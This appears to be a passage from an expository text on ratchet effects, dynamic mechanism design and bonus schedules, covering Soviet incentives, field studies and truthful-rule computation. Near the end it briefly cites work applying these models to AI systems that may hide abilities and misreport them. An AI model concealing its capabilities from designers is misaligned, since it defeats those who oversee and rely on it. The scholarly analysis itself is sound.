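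In this simple model, revisions either distort the reports or make no difference. They can still be worthwhile when the first target may be badly wrong, because they bring the target closer to what the agent can do. Freixas and colleagues cite a 1979 result by Holmstrom that a revision procedure is preferable to a fixed scheme despite the ratchet effect.

### The Soviet plan bonus

The agent also gains by arguing for a lower first target. In the example, a fixed target of 9 instead of 10 would bring the group another 10 every year. Soviet enterprises had the same reason to understate what they could produce. A reform that began in 1971 let each enterprise choose its own plan and paid it for choosing an ambitious one. Weitzman analyzed the reform in *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (1976), before his work on the ratchet principle.

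The planners start by giving the enterprise a tentative target and a tentative bonus fund. The enterprise then picks its plan, and three rates determine what it receives:

- β is added to the fund for each unit by which the plan exceeds the tentative target, and subtracted for each unit by which it falls short.
- α is added for each unit of actual output above the plan.
- γ is subtracted for each unit of actual output below the plan.

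The scheme works only if α < β < γ. Soviet instructions required α to be at least 30% below β and γ at least 30% above it.

Suppose the rates are 7, 10 and 13, the tentative target is 100, the fund is 500, and the enterprise knows it can make 120 units. If it plans for 120, it gets 500 plus 200, or 700. If it plans for 110 and makes 120, it gets 500 plus 100 for the plan and 70 for the excess, or 670. If it plans for 130 and makes 120, it gets 500 plus 300, less 130 for the shortfall, which is also 670. Both wrong plans lose 3 per unit, because a unit made above the plan earns 7 instead of 10, and a planned unit that isn't made adds 10 to the fund but then costs 13.

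When output is uncertain, an enterprise that raises its plan by one unit gains β − α if output meets the plan and loses γ − β if it doesn't. The enterprise raises its plan until the expected gain equals the expected loss, which happens when the probability of meeting the plan is (γ − β)/(γ − α). With α = 7, β = 10 and γ = 13, this probability is one-half, so the planners receive the enterprise's median forecast. With γ = 16 it would be two-thirds, and the plan would be more cautious. An enterprise that dislikes risk also plans more cautiously.

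Over a single year, the enterprise does best under this rule by planning honestly. Now suppose that next year's tentative target rises by half of the amount by which this year's plan exceeds the current tentative target, while the tentative fund stays at 500. If the enterprise plans for 110 and makes 120, it loses 30 this year compared with planning for 120. But next year's tentative target will be 105 instead of 110, which is worth 50, so the enterprise gains 20 overall by planning low. With one year to follow and no discounting, honest planning is the better choice only if the share carried into the next target is no more than (β − α)/β, which is 30% at these rates. With four years to follow, the limit falls to about 8.5%.

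The planners could base the next target on actual output instead of the plan. The enterprise would then have no reason to understate a plan it intended to beat, but it would have the same reason to produce less as Weitzman's later enterprise.

Weitzman acknowledged that the reform had not removed this problem, but left it out of his formal model as "very messy". He thought it would be less acute than before because the authorities intended to fix the rates and tentative targets for a whole five-year plan, which would postpone the penalty for good results until the next plan. But he noted that the authorities had sometimes adjusted earlier schemes to reduce differences between enterprises' bonus funds, and that doing this systematically would defeat the purpose. Snowberger (1977), in *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, a comment on Weitzman's article, began the analysis of a two-period case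 in which planners adjust tentative targets to past results.

In university lecture slides, Grigoriadis states that the plan bonus did not work in practice because the planner would set a higher target for the next period, and treats this as a problem of commitment. The 30% limit shows that an enterprise would understate its plan even if the planners published their revision formula and followed it.

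### How people respond to ratcheting targets

Laboratory experiments have produced the ratchet effect under some conditions but not others. Bojilov and colleagues report that Cooper and others found strong evidence of restricted output in a 1999 experiment with Chinese students and firm managers. In a 2018 experiment by Cardella and Depew, participants restricted their output when it was measured individually. When only the group's output was measured, they held back only if they could communicate, as members of a research group can when they write their annual report together.

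Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, observed substantial ratchet effects in an experiment without a competitive labor market, but the effects almost vanished when they introduced competition, whether market conditions favored firms or workers. A productive worker who can take an outside offer does not have to accept the harsher terms that would follow from revealing his ability. Many experts inside a company have few equivalent jobs elsewhere, and the company cannot easily replace them, so this protection may be weak where the principal depends most on reports.

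The agent also has to notice that the rule rewards holding back. Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023), in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, tested this in a large warehouse. They randomly assigned 1,294 new workers either to a scheme in which working faster now raised the target speed later or to one without this feature. Their model of fully rational workers predicted that effort would fall by at least 5.5%, but it fell by 0.1%, which is indistinguishable from zero. A second experiment with 1,447 workers lasted ten months, which gave them more time to learn, but effort still fell by only 1.0%. The workers did care about money, since their output had risen by 12.5% when the firm first added fixed-target bonuses to their hourly wages.

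Abeler and colleagues then gave workers from the same warehouse an online task. Under a version of the warehouse scheme, 19% mentioned the effect on later targets when they described the best way to work. Under a simpler version, 44% did, and their effort was very close to the model's prediction. In the final version of the paper, published in 2025, Abeler and colleagues still conclude that workers put in more effort than a fully rational worker would.

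A complicated rule can therefore protect a principal for a while, but only from agents who do not work out its consequences. Abeler and colleagues found that workers who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking responded more strongly. A research group that reports once a year has more time to think about what to write than a warehouse worker has to think while filling orders.

Salespeople at CCU, Chile's largest drinks company, appear to have understood their incentives very well. About half of their pay depends on their sales relative to monthly goals. Until August 2016, supervisors set the goals for about 320 of them at their discretion, and some supervisors raised goals much more than others did after a good month. The company then moved these salespeople to a published formula already used elsewhere in the firm and wrote it into their contracts. The goal became a weighted average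 of past sales, with half the weight on the same month a year earlier and half spread over the previous three months.

Bojilov and colleagues used data from 2015 to estimate how strongly each supervisor had ratcheted goals, and then compared how sales changed after the reform. Salespeople who had faced more ratcheting increased their sales by more, a difference of about 19% for each standard deviation of earlier ratcheting. Sales adjusted immediately, and the response did not vary with education. Going from no ratcheting to some had about twice the effect of going from an average to a high level. Removing ratcheting altogether would have raised sales by 34 to 39%, which Bojilov and colleagues consider an upper bound because the company would have to promise never to use past sales in setting goals.

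The published formula still gave salespeople a reason to hold back. Its weights add up to one, so an extra peso of sales adds one peso in total to the goals of the following twelve months. From March 2017 to June 2019, when the formula applied to everyone, daily sales fell as salespeople approached their goals. They sold 11.8% less per day at 90 to 100% of the month's goal than when they were below 80% of it, 18.1% less just above the goal, and 27% less beyond 120%. A cap on pay at 125% may have caused some of the decline above the goal, but it does not explain why sales slowed before salespeople reached the goal. This is the clearest field evidence that agents can hold back even when the principal follows an announced formula.

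Executives seem to fare differently. In *The Ratchet Effect* (2024), Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer argue that earlier tests could find a ratchet effect where there was none, because they looked at whether targets rise after good results. Good results often reflect a lasting improvement, and a target that rises by less than the improvement is easier to meet than the old one. Suppose a manager beats a target of 100 by 10 and knows that 8 of the 10 will last. If the next target is 104, the manager can expect to beat it by 4.

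Matejka and colleagues used nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019 to track how difficult managers thought their targets were. Targets rose after good years, but managers found the next target easier, so Matejka and colleagues reject the ratchet effect for high-level managers. This pattern was stronger where managers had more private information about future performance and where long-term commitments were more credible. Perceived difficulty is an indirect measure that does not show how much the managers could have achieved. Still, the study shows that a rising target does not prove that the company is punishing success.

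### Commitment against discretion

The Chilean reform replaced supervisors' judgment with a formula, and salespeople whose supervisors had rarely raised goals faced more ratcheting afterwards. The results show that ratcheting goals does harm whether a supervisor or a formula sets them, but not that formulas are better in general.

A fixed formula requires the principal to decide in advance how to treat every kind of good result. A target should go up if new equipment has made the work permanently easier, but not if a large order came in by luck. Strategic Finance, a magazine for management accountants, argues that a contract covering all such possibilities is nearly impossible to write, and recommends trust between managers and employees instead. It draws on a study by Bol and Lill of banks that belonged to the same cooperative but had separate boards, each of which set its own manager's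 targets. Boards added about 60% of any profit above the target to the next target where trust was low, and about 27% where it was high.

By the formula above, with no end date and a 10% interest rate, managers would keep about 14% of the bonus for an extra unit in the first case and 27% in the second. Managers who had already met their annual target behaved as if they noticed the difference. Their performance in the next quarter fell by 13% in low-trust banks and rose by 2% in high-trust banks.

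Trust of this kind partly substitutes for a binding promise. A board that will deal with the same manager for years has a reason not to exploit what it learns, because the manager can respond by holding back from then on. The board also remains free to raise a target when conditions really have changed. But the study compares banks that already differed in trust, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

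A principal without commitment or trust may still learn the truth gradually. *Progressive Learning* (Acharya and Ortner, 2017) studies a principal who can promise payment only for the current period, and an agent whose fixed cost of working only the agent knows. The work's value to the principal varies, and both sides can see it. Suppose the agent's cost is either 2 or 8, and the work is worth 10 in good times and 5 in bad times. Because the cost is probably 8, the principal offers 8 in good times. The agent would accept this at either cost, so the principal learns nothing.

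In bad times, hiring a high-cost agent is not worthwhile. The principal can make a lower offer that only a low-cost agent would accept, but an agent who accepts it reveals the low cost and can no longer earn a surplus of 6 if good times return. If the next period counts twice as much as this one and good times have a 10% chance of returning, the agent gives up 1.2 by accepting. An offer of 3.2 covers that loss and the agent's cost of 2. If good times are certain to return, the agent would need 14, which a high-cost agent would also accept, so the principal would learn nothing. The principal therefore pays least to learn the agent's cost when business is bad and likely to stay bad.

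Acharya and Ortner show that, over many periods, such a principal may learn more and more about the agent's cost, and under some conditions does as well in the long run as if it had known that cost from the start. In other cases the principal stops learning early, or how much it learns depends on whether bad times come soon enough. When the value of the work never changes and both sides care enough about the future, the principal never learns the agent's cost. The argument also assumes that the agent's cost stays the same, so the principal can keep using what it has learned. A research group's progress can change every year, so knowing last year's progress may be little help in judging this year's.

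Short-term contracts become more expensive in long relationships when effort is hidden. In *The Curse of Long Horizons* (Bhaskar and Mailath, 2018), neither side knows at first how difficult the job is, and the principal can commit to only one period's pay at a time. An agent who secretly shirks produces poor results, which the principal blames on the job's difficulty. The principal then offers more generous terms in the next period, although the agent knows the job is probably easier than the principal believes.

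To deter shirking, the principal has to tie pay more closely to results and compensate the agent for the added risk. Steeper rewards in later periods increase the agent's gain from having misled the principal earlier, so rewards in earlier periods have to be steeper still. Bhaskar and Mailath show that, under certain conditions on how results reflect effort and difficulty, the gain from shirking grows at least in proportion to the time remaining. In a long enough relationship, a principal who cannot commit does better not to induce effort in some periods.

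## What honest reporting over several years requires

A principal that can commit until the last year avoids the rising cost of short-term contracts, but it still has to find a rule that makes honest reporting the agent's best choice. The agent can plan lies across several years, so it isn't enough for honesty to be the better choice in each year considered separately.

### The exact condition

Let s_t be the true state in year t. The committed rule turns the reports so far, and the decisions already taken, into a decision a_t and a payment w_t to the agent. The decision is worth v_t(s_t, a_t) to the agent, which depends on the true state and not on the reported one. Over T years, a reporting strategy r earns the agent

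U(r) = E[(v_1(s_1, a_1) + w_1) + … + (v_T(s_T, a_T) + w_T)],

where E stands for the average over everything that chance may decide. The rule is truthful if

U(honesty) ≥ U(r) for every reporting strategy r.

A lie changes this total only through the principal's payments and decisions, including the effect of those decisions on later states.

The averages are what the agent expects before year 1, so in an unlucky run of years, honesty may leave the agent worse off than some lie would have. But in every situation that an honest agent can reach, honesty must have at least as high an expected payoff as any lie. If some lie had a higher one, the agent could add that single lie to an otherwise honest plan and raise its overall average.

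### Testing one lie at a time

The research group's 2^62 reporting strategies are too many to check one by one. Zhang and Conitzer prove that checking single lies is enough. Being honest from now on must earn the agent at least as much as lying once and being honest afterwards. This must hold for every reported history, meaning every series of reports the principal may have on file, and every true state the agent may now be in.

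Write V_t(h, s) for what the agent expects from year t onward if the file contains the reports h, the true state is s, and the agent is honest from then on. Suppose the agent considers reporting s′ instead, which would lead to the decision a′ and the payment w′. The test is

V_t(h, s) ≥ v_t(s, a′) + w′ + Σ P(s″ | s, a′) · V_{t+1}(h + s′, s″),

where the sum runs over next year's possible states s″, and P(s″ | s, a′) is the chance of each. The false report s′ goes into the file, but the odds for next year depend on the true state s.

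With two states, five years and a rule that involves no chance, there are only 62 such inequalities, one for each combination of reported history and true state. If the principal can also choose randomly between two decisions each year, the history must include those decisions, and the total rises to 682.

The test is sufficient because it can be applied backward from the last year. Any lie in year 5, the last year, is a single lie, so if the test holds, the agent does best to be honest that year, whatever it has reported before. In year 4, the agent knows that honesty will be its best choice next year, so it only has to consider a lie in year 4 followed by honesty, which the test also rules out. The same reasoning works back to year 1.

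The test has to include files that contain lies. Suppose a group is on schedule in both years of a two-year project, cares only about pay, and faces this rule:

| Reports in years 1 and 2 | Total pay |
|---|---|
| On schedule, on schedule | 20 |
| Behind, on schedule | 12 |
| On schedule, behind | 15 |
| Behind, behind | 25 |

Compared with complete honesty, lying in only one of the two years loses money, but lying in both gains 5. The test detects this in year 2. If the file reads "behind" and the group is on schedule, the group's total is 12 if it reports honestly and 25 if it lies again. The same inequality applies to a group that really was behind in year 1 and has since recovered, because in year 2 the two groups have the same file, true state and choices.

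This works only if the current state includes everything from the past that still affects the future. If a shortcut taken in year 2 can delay the work in year 4, the state in year 3 has to include the shortcut, and the group has to report it.

Game theorists call the result the one-shot deviation principle. *On Incentive Compatibility in Dynamic Mechanism Design With Exit Option* (Zhang and Zhu, 2019) establishes a version for an agent who can also quit in any year. Reporting and quitting have to be analyzed together, because a lie that would cost the agent money next year may still be profitable if the agent plans to leave first. In the paper's model, the principal can influence when the agent leaves with a payment that depends only on the departure date, such as a fee for leaving early.

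### Why the rule may need to remember earlier reports

A principal that can observe the state directly loses nothing by using a memoryless rule, which depends only on the year and the current state. But if it has to rely on the agent's reports, it can lose almost all of its payoff by ignoring earlier ones, as a small constructed example shows.

One of n equally likely states holds in both years, and the company has n possible actions, one to match each state. In year 1 the company earns 1 if its action matches the state, and the group earns 1 if the action does not match. In year 2 only the group's payoff depends on the action, and the group earns 1 if the action matches. Suppose the company takes the action that matches the year 1 report in both years and ignores the year 2 report.

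| Year 1 report | Group, year 1 | Group, year 2 | Group, total | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| False | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the group lies, it gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in the second, so honesty is a best reply. The company then earns 1, the most it could earn even if it knew the state.

Under a memoryless rule, the year 1 report has no effect on year 2, so the group sends whichever report makes the matching action least likely in year 1. The chance of a match is then no higher than its average over all n reports. Since the chances of the n actions add up to 1 after any report, the chance of a match, averaged over the n states, is at most 1/n. The company could do as well by choosing an action at random. With ten states, it earns at most 0.1 instead of 1.

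The example assumes that an indifferent agent tells the truth, but the company can break the tie with little loss. If it deliberately takes a wrong action in year 1 with 1% probability, the group earns 1.01 by being honest and less than 1 by lying, while the company still earns 0.99.

Ties are a special case of a more general problem. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer, 2026) examines this problem for several agents who report once, at the same time. Suppose two team members report separately, and each does best by doing what the other does. Both may tell the truth, but both may also lie, because neither gains by being the only honest one. Whitmeyer proves that the principal can always limit itself to rules that ask only for the state, if and only if it assumes that the agents will settle on the outcome it likes best.

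A more cautious principal may need a rule with an extra message. In Whitmeyer's example, sending this message is always better for an agent than lying, and once nobody lies, telling the truth is better than sending the message. A principal that can use payments freely can usually do without the extra message. When each agent's information is independent of the others' and concerns only that agent's interests, suitable payments make honesty the only equilibrium at almost no cost to the principal.

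Zhang and Conitzer prove that for any fraction, however small, there is a setting in which the best memoryless rule earns the principal no more than that fraction of what the best rule earns. Some good rules still need no memory, such as the falling raises that kept the group honest in the earlier five-year example.

### Computing the best rule

Because it is enough to check single lies, a computer can search for the principal's best truthful rule. Zhang and Conitzer write the search as a linear program, which maximizes a weighted sum of unknowns subject to limits on other weighted sums of them. Standard software solves such problems efficiently.

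Zhang and Conitzer's linear program uses the chance of a whole path as the unknown. The unknowns could instead be the probabilities in the rule itself, such as the chance of approving a hire after a certain series of reports. But then the chance of reaching a particular situation in year 5 would be a product of unknowns from the earlier years, which a linear program can't contain. Here h stands for the states and decisions of the earlier years.

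- x(h, s, a) is the chance that the history is h, the state is now s and the principal takes decision a.
- z(h, s) is the chance of reaching history h and state s at all.
- y(h, s) is the payment in that situation, multiplied by z(h, s).
- u(h, s) is what an honest agent expects from then on, multiplied by z(h, s).
- u(h, s, s′) is what the agent expects if it reports s′ once and is honest afterwards, multiplied by z(h, s′).

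The flow constraints keep these probabilities consistent. The x values for all decisions in a situation must add up to z, and each x, multiplied by the probability of the next state, gives a z for the following year. Suppose the group has a 0.5 probability of being behind in year 1, so z is 0.5, and the rule then approves a hire with probability 0.6. Then x is 0.3. If a group that gets help has an 80% chance of being on schedule the next year, z for that situation is 0.24. Once the software has found the best x and z, the principal recovers its rule by dividing x by z, which here gives 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

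The honesty constraints are the single-lie tests. The two sides of each test have different multipliers because one state may be more likely than the other, but the ratio of the multipliers is known, so the constraint stays linear.

The program must also specify what happens after a report that an honest agent could never send, such as an impossible change of state. A lying agent might send one, so Zhang and Conitzer give paths containing such reports a "phantom" probability of 1. The honesty constraints then include these paths, although the paths don't count toward either side's earnings when the agent is honest.

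Participation constraints keep the agent from leaving. The weaker kind requires that the agent expect to gain from the relationship as a whole when it starts. The stronger kind requires this in every year, after every history, so that the agent never wants to leave. Without either, a principal that is free to charge the agent could raise its earnings without limit. The principal can also forbid payments or keep them within a range.

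Finding a rule that involves no chance is NP-hard even for a single year, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. A company that doesn't want to decide headcount by lottery can add yes-or-no variables to the program and use commercial software, which often works well in practice but isn't guaranteed to be fast.

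The program grows quickly with the number of years because it needs separate unknowns for each possible history. With two states and two decisions, a five-year problem has 1,364 unknowns of the x type alone, a ten-year problem has about 1.4 million, and a 20-year problem has about 1.5 trillion. More detail also enlarges the program. If the report covers two levels of progress and three levels of need, and the company chooses between two pay levels and three staffing decisions, a five-year problem already has about 62 million unknowns of this type.

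For the computation, the principal also needs to know the probability of every change of state and how much every decision is worth to the agent in every state. A company may find this information harder to obtain than the computing time.

### Why long horizons are hard

Zhang and Conitzer show that when the number of years can be arbitrarily large, no efficient algorithm can guarantee the principal more than seven-eighths of the best possible result, unless P = NP. This limit applies even to methods that avoid listing all the histories.

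The proof turns a well-known logical puzzle into a management problem. The puzzle is to set variables to true or false so that as many clauses as possible hold in a list, where a clause might be "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". In the management version, each clause is a state, and each variable is a year in which the principal chooses "true" or "false". The agent knows which clause applies. The principal earns 1 if at least one of its choices satisfies that clause, and the agent wants none of them to.

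Since their interests are opposed, the principal gains nothing by listening to the agent. It has to fix a series of choices in advance, and the best series satisfies the most clauses. Setting the variables at random satisfies a clause with three different variables seven times out of eight, and the computer scientist Johan Håstad proved that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share of the clauses unless P = NP.

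The difficulty in this proof comes from planning many years ahead without information, not from catching lies. It is also a worst case, so it does not prevent a company from computing a good rule for a five-year project with a few states.

### How much the best rule gains

Zhang and Conitzer tested their method on randomly generated settings. They drew the probability of each state change at random, and the principal's value for each decision in each state uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent's value was a mixture of the principal's value and a newly drawn random number, with the mixture set by a parameter η. The two sides' interests were identical at η = 1, unrelated at η = 0, and exactly opposed at η = −1. There were no payments.

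The experiment compared the best truthful rule with a "naive" rule, which would be best if the agent were always honest. Both were tested with an agent that reported whatever served it best. Each result was averaged over ten runs and compared with what the naive rule would have earned from an honest agent.

With only two states and two decisions, the naive rule earned about 75% of the benchmark when interests were opposed and about 85% when they were unrelated. The best rules earned about 95% in both cases, which changed little as years were added. In two-year settings with more states and decisions, the naive rule earned less than 20% with opposed interests and about 50% with unrelated ones. The best rules earned about 70% even with opposed interests.

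These figures are a better measure of how much a principal loses by believing a strategic agent than of the value of honest reports. When interests are exactly opposed, the best rule against a patient agent ignores the reports. It can still score well, because in a small setting a fixed decision is not much worse than an informed one. In a single year with two equally likely states, two decisions and random values between 0 and 1, a principal who knows the state earns 0.667 on average, and one who decides without knowing it earns 0.617, about 92% as much. With more states and decisions, information matters more, and a rule that ignores the reports scores lower.

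Random settings also lack the structure of a real project, where more staff usually means more progress and good years tend to follow good years, so the percentages can't predict what a company would gain. They show that a rule designed for an honest agent can perform far worse than one that takes lying into account, even when the two sides' interests are unrelated rather than opposed.

### Short-sighted agents

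A short-sighted agent cares only about the current year. Zhang and Conitzer suggest that this could describe a research group with high turnover, in which each researcher stays for one year.

The principal's problem is then much easier, because the best rule depends only on the year, the previous state, the previous decision and the current report. The principal can compute it by working backward from the last year, solving one small single-year problem for each combination of year, previous state and previous decision. With two states and two decisions, 20 years require about 80 of these problems, whereas the problem for a patient agent has 1.5 trillion unknowns.

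The principal can also collect information before a short-sighted agent has any reason to hide it. Suppose the same one of n states holds in both years, and nothing is at stake in year 1. In year 2 the principal earns 1 if its action matches the state, and the agent earns 1 if it doesn't. The principal asks for the state in year 1 and acts on the answer in year 2. A short-sighted agent has nothing to gain from lying in year 1, so the principal earns 1. A patient agent would lie in year 1 because it would expect the principal to act on its answer in year 2.

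An agent's short-sightedness can hurt the principal when the two want similar things. In the simulations, a short-sighted agent reduced the principal's earnings under the naive rule even when their interests were identical, because it misreported to get a small benefit now and gave up a larger one later. With the best rule for each type of agent, the principal did better with a short-sighted agent when their interests were strongly opposed, and with a patient one when their interests were aligned or only mildly opposed. The switch came at η of about −0.25.

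### When the truth comes out after each year

So far we have assumed that the principal never learns whether a report was true. In many projects it finds out later, when a prototype works or fails. It still needs the report because it has to decide on staff before then, but it can make later payments depend on whether earlier reports were honest.

Suppose a five-year rule pays 10 for each report of good news, good and bad years are equally likely, and the agent cares only about payments. If the principal never learns the truth, the agent reports good news every year. Now suppose the principal learns the truth at the end of each year and stops all later payments after a lie. In year 5 there are no later payments to lose, so the agent reports good news regardless of the truth and collects 10. A lie in year 4 therefore gains 10 and forfeits 10, which leaves the agent indifferent. In years 3,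 2 and 1, a lie still gains 10 but forfeits 15, 20 and 25 on average, so the agent reports honestly.

If the principal holds back only the year 5 payment until the truth is known, the agent lies in year 4 instead. A clean record is then worth only 5 at the start of year 5, because the agent can expect that year's payment of 10 only half the time. A false claim in year 4 therefore gains 10 and forfeits 5. If the principal holds back the payment every year until it has checked the report, the agent gains nothing by lying.

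Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) show in *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems* that learning the truth afterwards also makes the best rule much easier to compute. In their model, both sides may have private information, but at the end of each period both learn the state and everything that happened. What either side can achieve from then on depends only on the last state and decisions. For each combination of state and decisions, their algorithm finds every pair of future earnings for the principal and the agent that some rule could deliver. It works backward from the last period, using the later sets of pairs to build the earlier ones.

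The computing time then grows only polynomially with the number of periods. The resulting rule is fully truthful and as close to optimal as the principal likes, although greater precision takes longer. The full rule would still be too long to write down, so the principal computes each decision as needed. Both sides have to learn the truth, because without this condition the general problem is PSPACE-hard, a class at least as difficult as the NP-hard problems above. It stays that hard even if only the principal sees everything.

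Gan and colleagues also consider a principal that doesn't know the odds of each change of state and has to learn them by repeating the whole relationship many times, which a company with one five-year project can't do. While the principal is learning, honesty is only approximately the agent's best choice, and the method assumes that the agent won't lie for a very small gain.

The pairs of future earnings replace the long record of reports. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea where the principal sees the state but not the agent's effort. There too, memoryless rules, which ignore what happened earlier, can earn the principal less because they leave it unable to threaten cuts to later pay, and finding even a nearly optimal memoryless rule is NP-hard. But the principal can compute a nearly optimal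 rule efficiently if, instead of tracking the full history, it summarizes the past in one number, the amount it has promised the agent from now on.

One number is enough because the principal can see the state. If the state stays private, the same promise may be worth different amounts to agents in different states. In the two-year memory example, a promise to take action 3 in year 2 is worth 1 to a group in state 3 and nothing to a group in any other state. The company has to remember which state the group reported as well as how much it owes.

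### When lying is costly or partly checkable

The revelation principle lets a company consider only rules under which the agent reports truthfully, but it assumes that the agent can send any report at no cost. *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart, 2017) gives a small example in which this assumption fails and only a rule that leads the agent to lie works.

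A seller has a crate of produce that is fresh, decent or rotten. The buyer wants to accept the crate unless it is rotten, but sees only how it looks. A sale is worth 20 to the seller, who can use dyes and scents to improve the crate's appearance at these costs:

| True quality | To look fresh | To look decent | To look rotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decent | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotten | 30 | 10 | 0 |

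If the buyer accepts every crate that looks fresh or decent, a seller with a rotten crate pays 10 to make it look decent and gains 10 overall. If the buyer accepts only crates that look fresh, making a rotten crate look fresh costs 30 and isn't worth it. A seller with a decent crate pays 10 to make it look fresh and still gains 10. The buyer then accepts exactly the right crates, even though sellers of decent produce misrepresent it.

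No truthful rule can do this, because to accept decent crates that look decent, the buyer has to accept everything that looks decent, including disguised rotten produce. The usual proof of the revelation principle fails here because it has the principal lie on the agent's behalf. If the buyer treats a decent-looking crate as though the seller had already made it look fresh, a seller with a rotten crate needs to pay only 10 for a result that used to cost 30.

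The revelation principle can also fail when lying does the agent no direct harm but the principal can rule out some lies. *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) identifies when the principle holds. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021) gives the condition for its setting: if type A can pass as type B, and B can pass as type C, then A must also be able to pass as C.

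The condition fails when each agent can exaggerate a little but not a lot. Suppose projects are weak, fair or strong, and any team can make its project look one grade better. The company wants to fund the fair and strong ones. If it funds every project that looks at least fair, teams with weak projects can exaggerate and get funded too. If it funds only projects that look strong, teams with fair projects exaggerate and get funded, while teams with weak projects can't reach the threshold. Lowering the threshold so that teams with fair projects could report honestly would let in the weak projects.

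Without the revelation principle, finding the best rule is also harder. Zhang and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even when there are only two possible outcomes and all agents want the same one.

One response is to separate what the agent claims from the evidence it must present. Strausz's *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (2017) treats the evidence as part of the principal's decision. In the funding example, a fair team would truthfully call its project fair, and the rule would then require it to present the project as strong. A weak team could make the same claim but couldn't produce the evidence. Honest claims can then lead to every outcome that lying could, so the revelation principle holds again. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) similarly finds that Myerson's 1982 form of the principle still applies when misreporting is costly.

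Kephart objects that this is of little help in finding a rule, because one still has to work out which evidence to require from each type of agent. The original principle was useful because it removed that step, which is the hard part of the search. Kephart and Conitzer (2021), a later journal article with the same title as the thesis, therefore identifies the conditions under which the original principle still holds when lying is costly.

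Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, proves a revelation principle for relationships that last many periods, with partly checkable reports and hidden actions. The paper applies it to AI systems whose abilities the designer doesn't fully know, but the result also covers other agents. It requires the same chain condition in every period: if one agent can imitate a second, and the second can imitate a third, the first must be able to imitate the third. This is plausible when an agent can hide an ability but can't fake one it lacks. The designer then has to judge each false report together with the best actions the agent could take after it, because an agent that lies about its abilities may also act differently.

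## Bonus rules with targets, thresholds and caps

Most managers' bonus plans are much simpler than a computed rule. In the typical plan that Jensen describes in *Paying People to Lie* (2003), the manager gets no bonus until performance reaches about 80% of the target, a sizeable bonus at that threshold, more for each further improvement, and nothing extra beyond about 120%. Bonham (2019), in *Recognition Rules and Compensation*, observes that executive pay packages still commonly have thresholds and caps, although research suggests that these give managers harmful incentives.

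A bonus plan with a target, threshold and cap is usually a memoryless rule, since this year's bonus depends only on this year's result. A manager can therefore gain by moving results from one year to another, even if the total stays the same.

### What each part of the schedule rewards

In this constructed example, the target is 100 points of profit. The company pays a bonus of 40 at 80 points and 3 more for each further point up to 120, so the manager gets 100 for hitting the target and never more than 160. Next year, the target and the true result will both be 100. The manager can move up to 10 points of profit between the two years.

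| True result this year | Best move | Results after the move | Two-year bonus if honest | Two-year bonus after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Push 10 into next year | 50 and 110 | 100 | 130 |
| 78 | Bring 2 forward | 80 and 98 | 100 | 134 |
| 100 | None | 100 and 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 130 | Push 10 into next year | 120 and 110 | 260 | 290 |

At 60 the manager can't reach the threshold, and a worse result won't reduce the bonus. The manager can write off assets early, pay next year's bills now or hold back sales, all of which make next year look better. Accountants call this a "big bath".

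At a profit of 78, the manager is 2 points short of the threshold and would come out slightly ahead even if gaining those 2 points reduced next year's profit by 13 points. Above the cap, extra profit adds nothing to this year's bonus, so the manager would benefit from moving 10 points into next year even if 9 of them were lost. The only range in which the manager gains nothing by moving profit is between the threshold and the cap.

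A manager who could reach the threshold by bringing points forward from next year may still prefer to take a bath, which means pushing points back into next year. If the year's result is 77, bringing 3 points forward gives a two-year bonus of 131, and pushing 10 back gives 130. If the result is 76, bringing 4 forward gives only 128, so the manager pushes 10 back instead.

Inflating a weak year is profitable because the bonus jumps at the threshold. Suppose the bonus instead starts from zero at 80 and rises by 5 a point, which still pays 100 on target. A manager at 78 now loses 10 by bringing profit forward and gains 50 by pushing it back. Even a manager at 85, who has earned a small bonus, does better by reporting 75 and saving 10 points for next year.

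### Fraud, accounting choices and real decisions

Some managers meet their bonus targets by inventing sales. Jensen describes managers who shipped fruit baskets that weighed the same as their product and booked them as sales. At the Korean unit of Lernout & Hauspie, a speech-software company, investigators found that 70% of nearly $160 million in reported sales was fictitious. One executive there earned $25 million in sales bonuses before the company fired him.

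Managers can also shift profit between years within the accounting rules, which leave them to judge, for example, how much customers will fail to pay or when a machine has lost its value. A cautious estimate this year lowers this year's profit and raises a later year's.

Managers can also shift real business between years, for example through the year-end discounts that Roychowdhury studied. Jensen watched a manufacturer announce in September that it would raise prices by 10% on 2 January, which encouraged customers to order before the year ended. By November its executives realized they would miss their bonus targets anyway, and they announced the largest quarterly loss in the company's history.

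### Schedules that steepen

A company might try to avoid the threshold and cap by paying more for each improvement as results get better. In Jensen's example, a manager earns $10,000 at 80% of budget, $12,000 at 100% and $20,000 at 120%. A manager who meets the budget every year earns $12,000 a year, but one who can alternate between 80% and 120% averages $15,000 a year for the same total performance.

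The manager would also accept a lower total performance over the two years. If the bonus rises in a straight line between 100% and 120%, a good year of 105% pays $14,000. Alternating between 80% and 105% then pays $24,000 over two years, the same as steady results of 100%, although the company has lost 15 percentage points of performance.

In January 2001, Chrysler introduced a plan of this kind for its dealers. A dealer who sold less than about 75% of a monthly target got nothing. Above that level, the plan paid $150 for every car sold that month if the dealer fell short of the target, $250 if the dealer reached it, and $500 if sales exceeded 110% of it. With a target of 100 cars, a dealer who sold 100 in each of two months would get $50,000. A dealer who sold 70 and then 120 would get $60,000, despite selling ten fewer cars in total.

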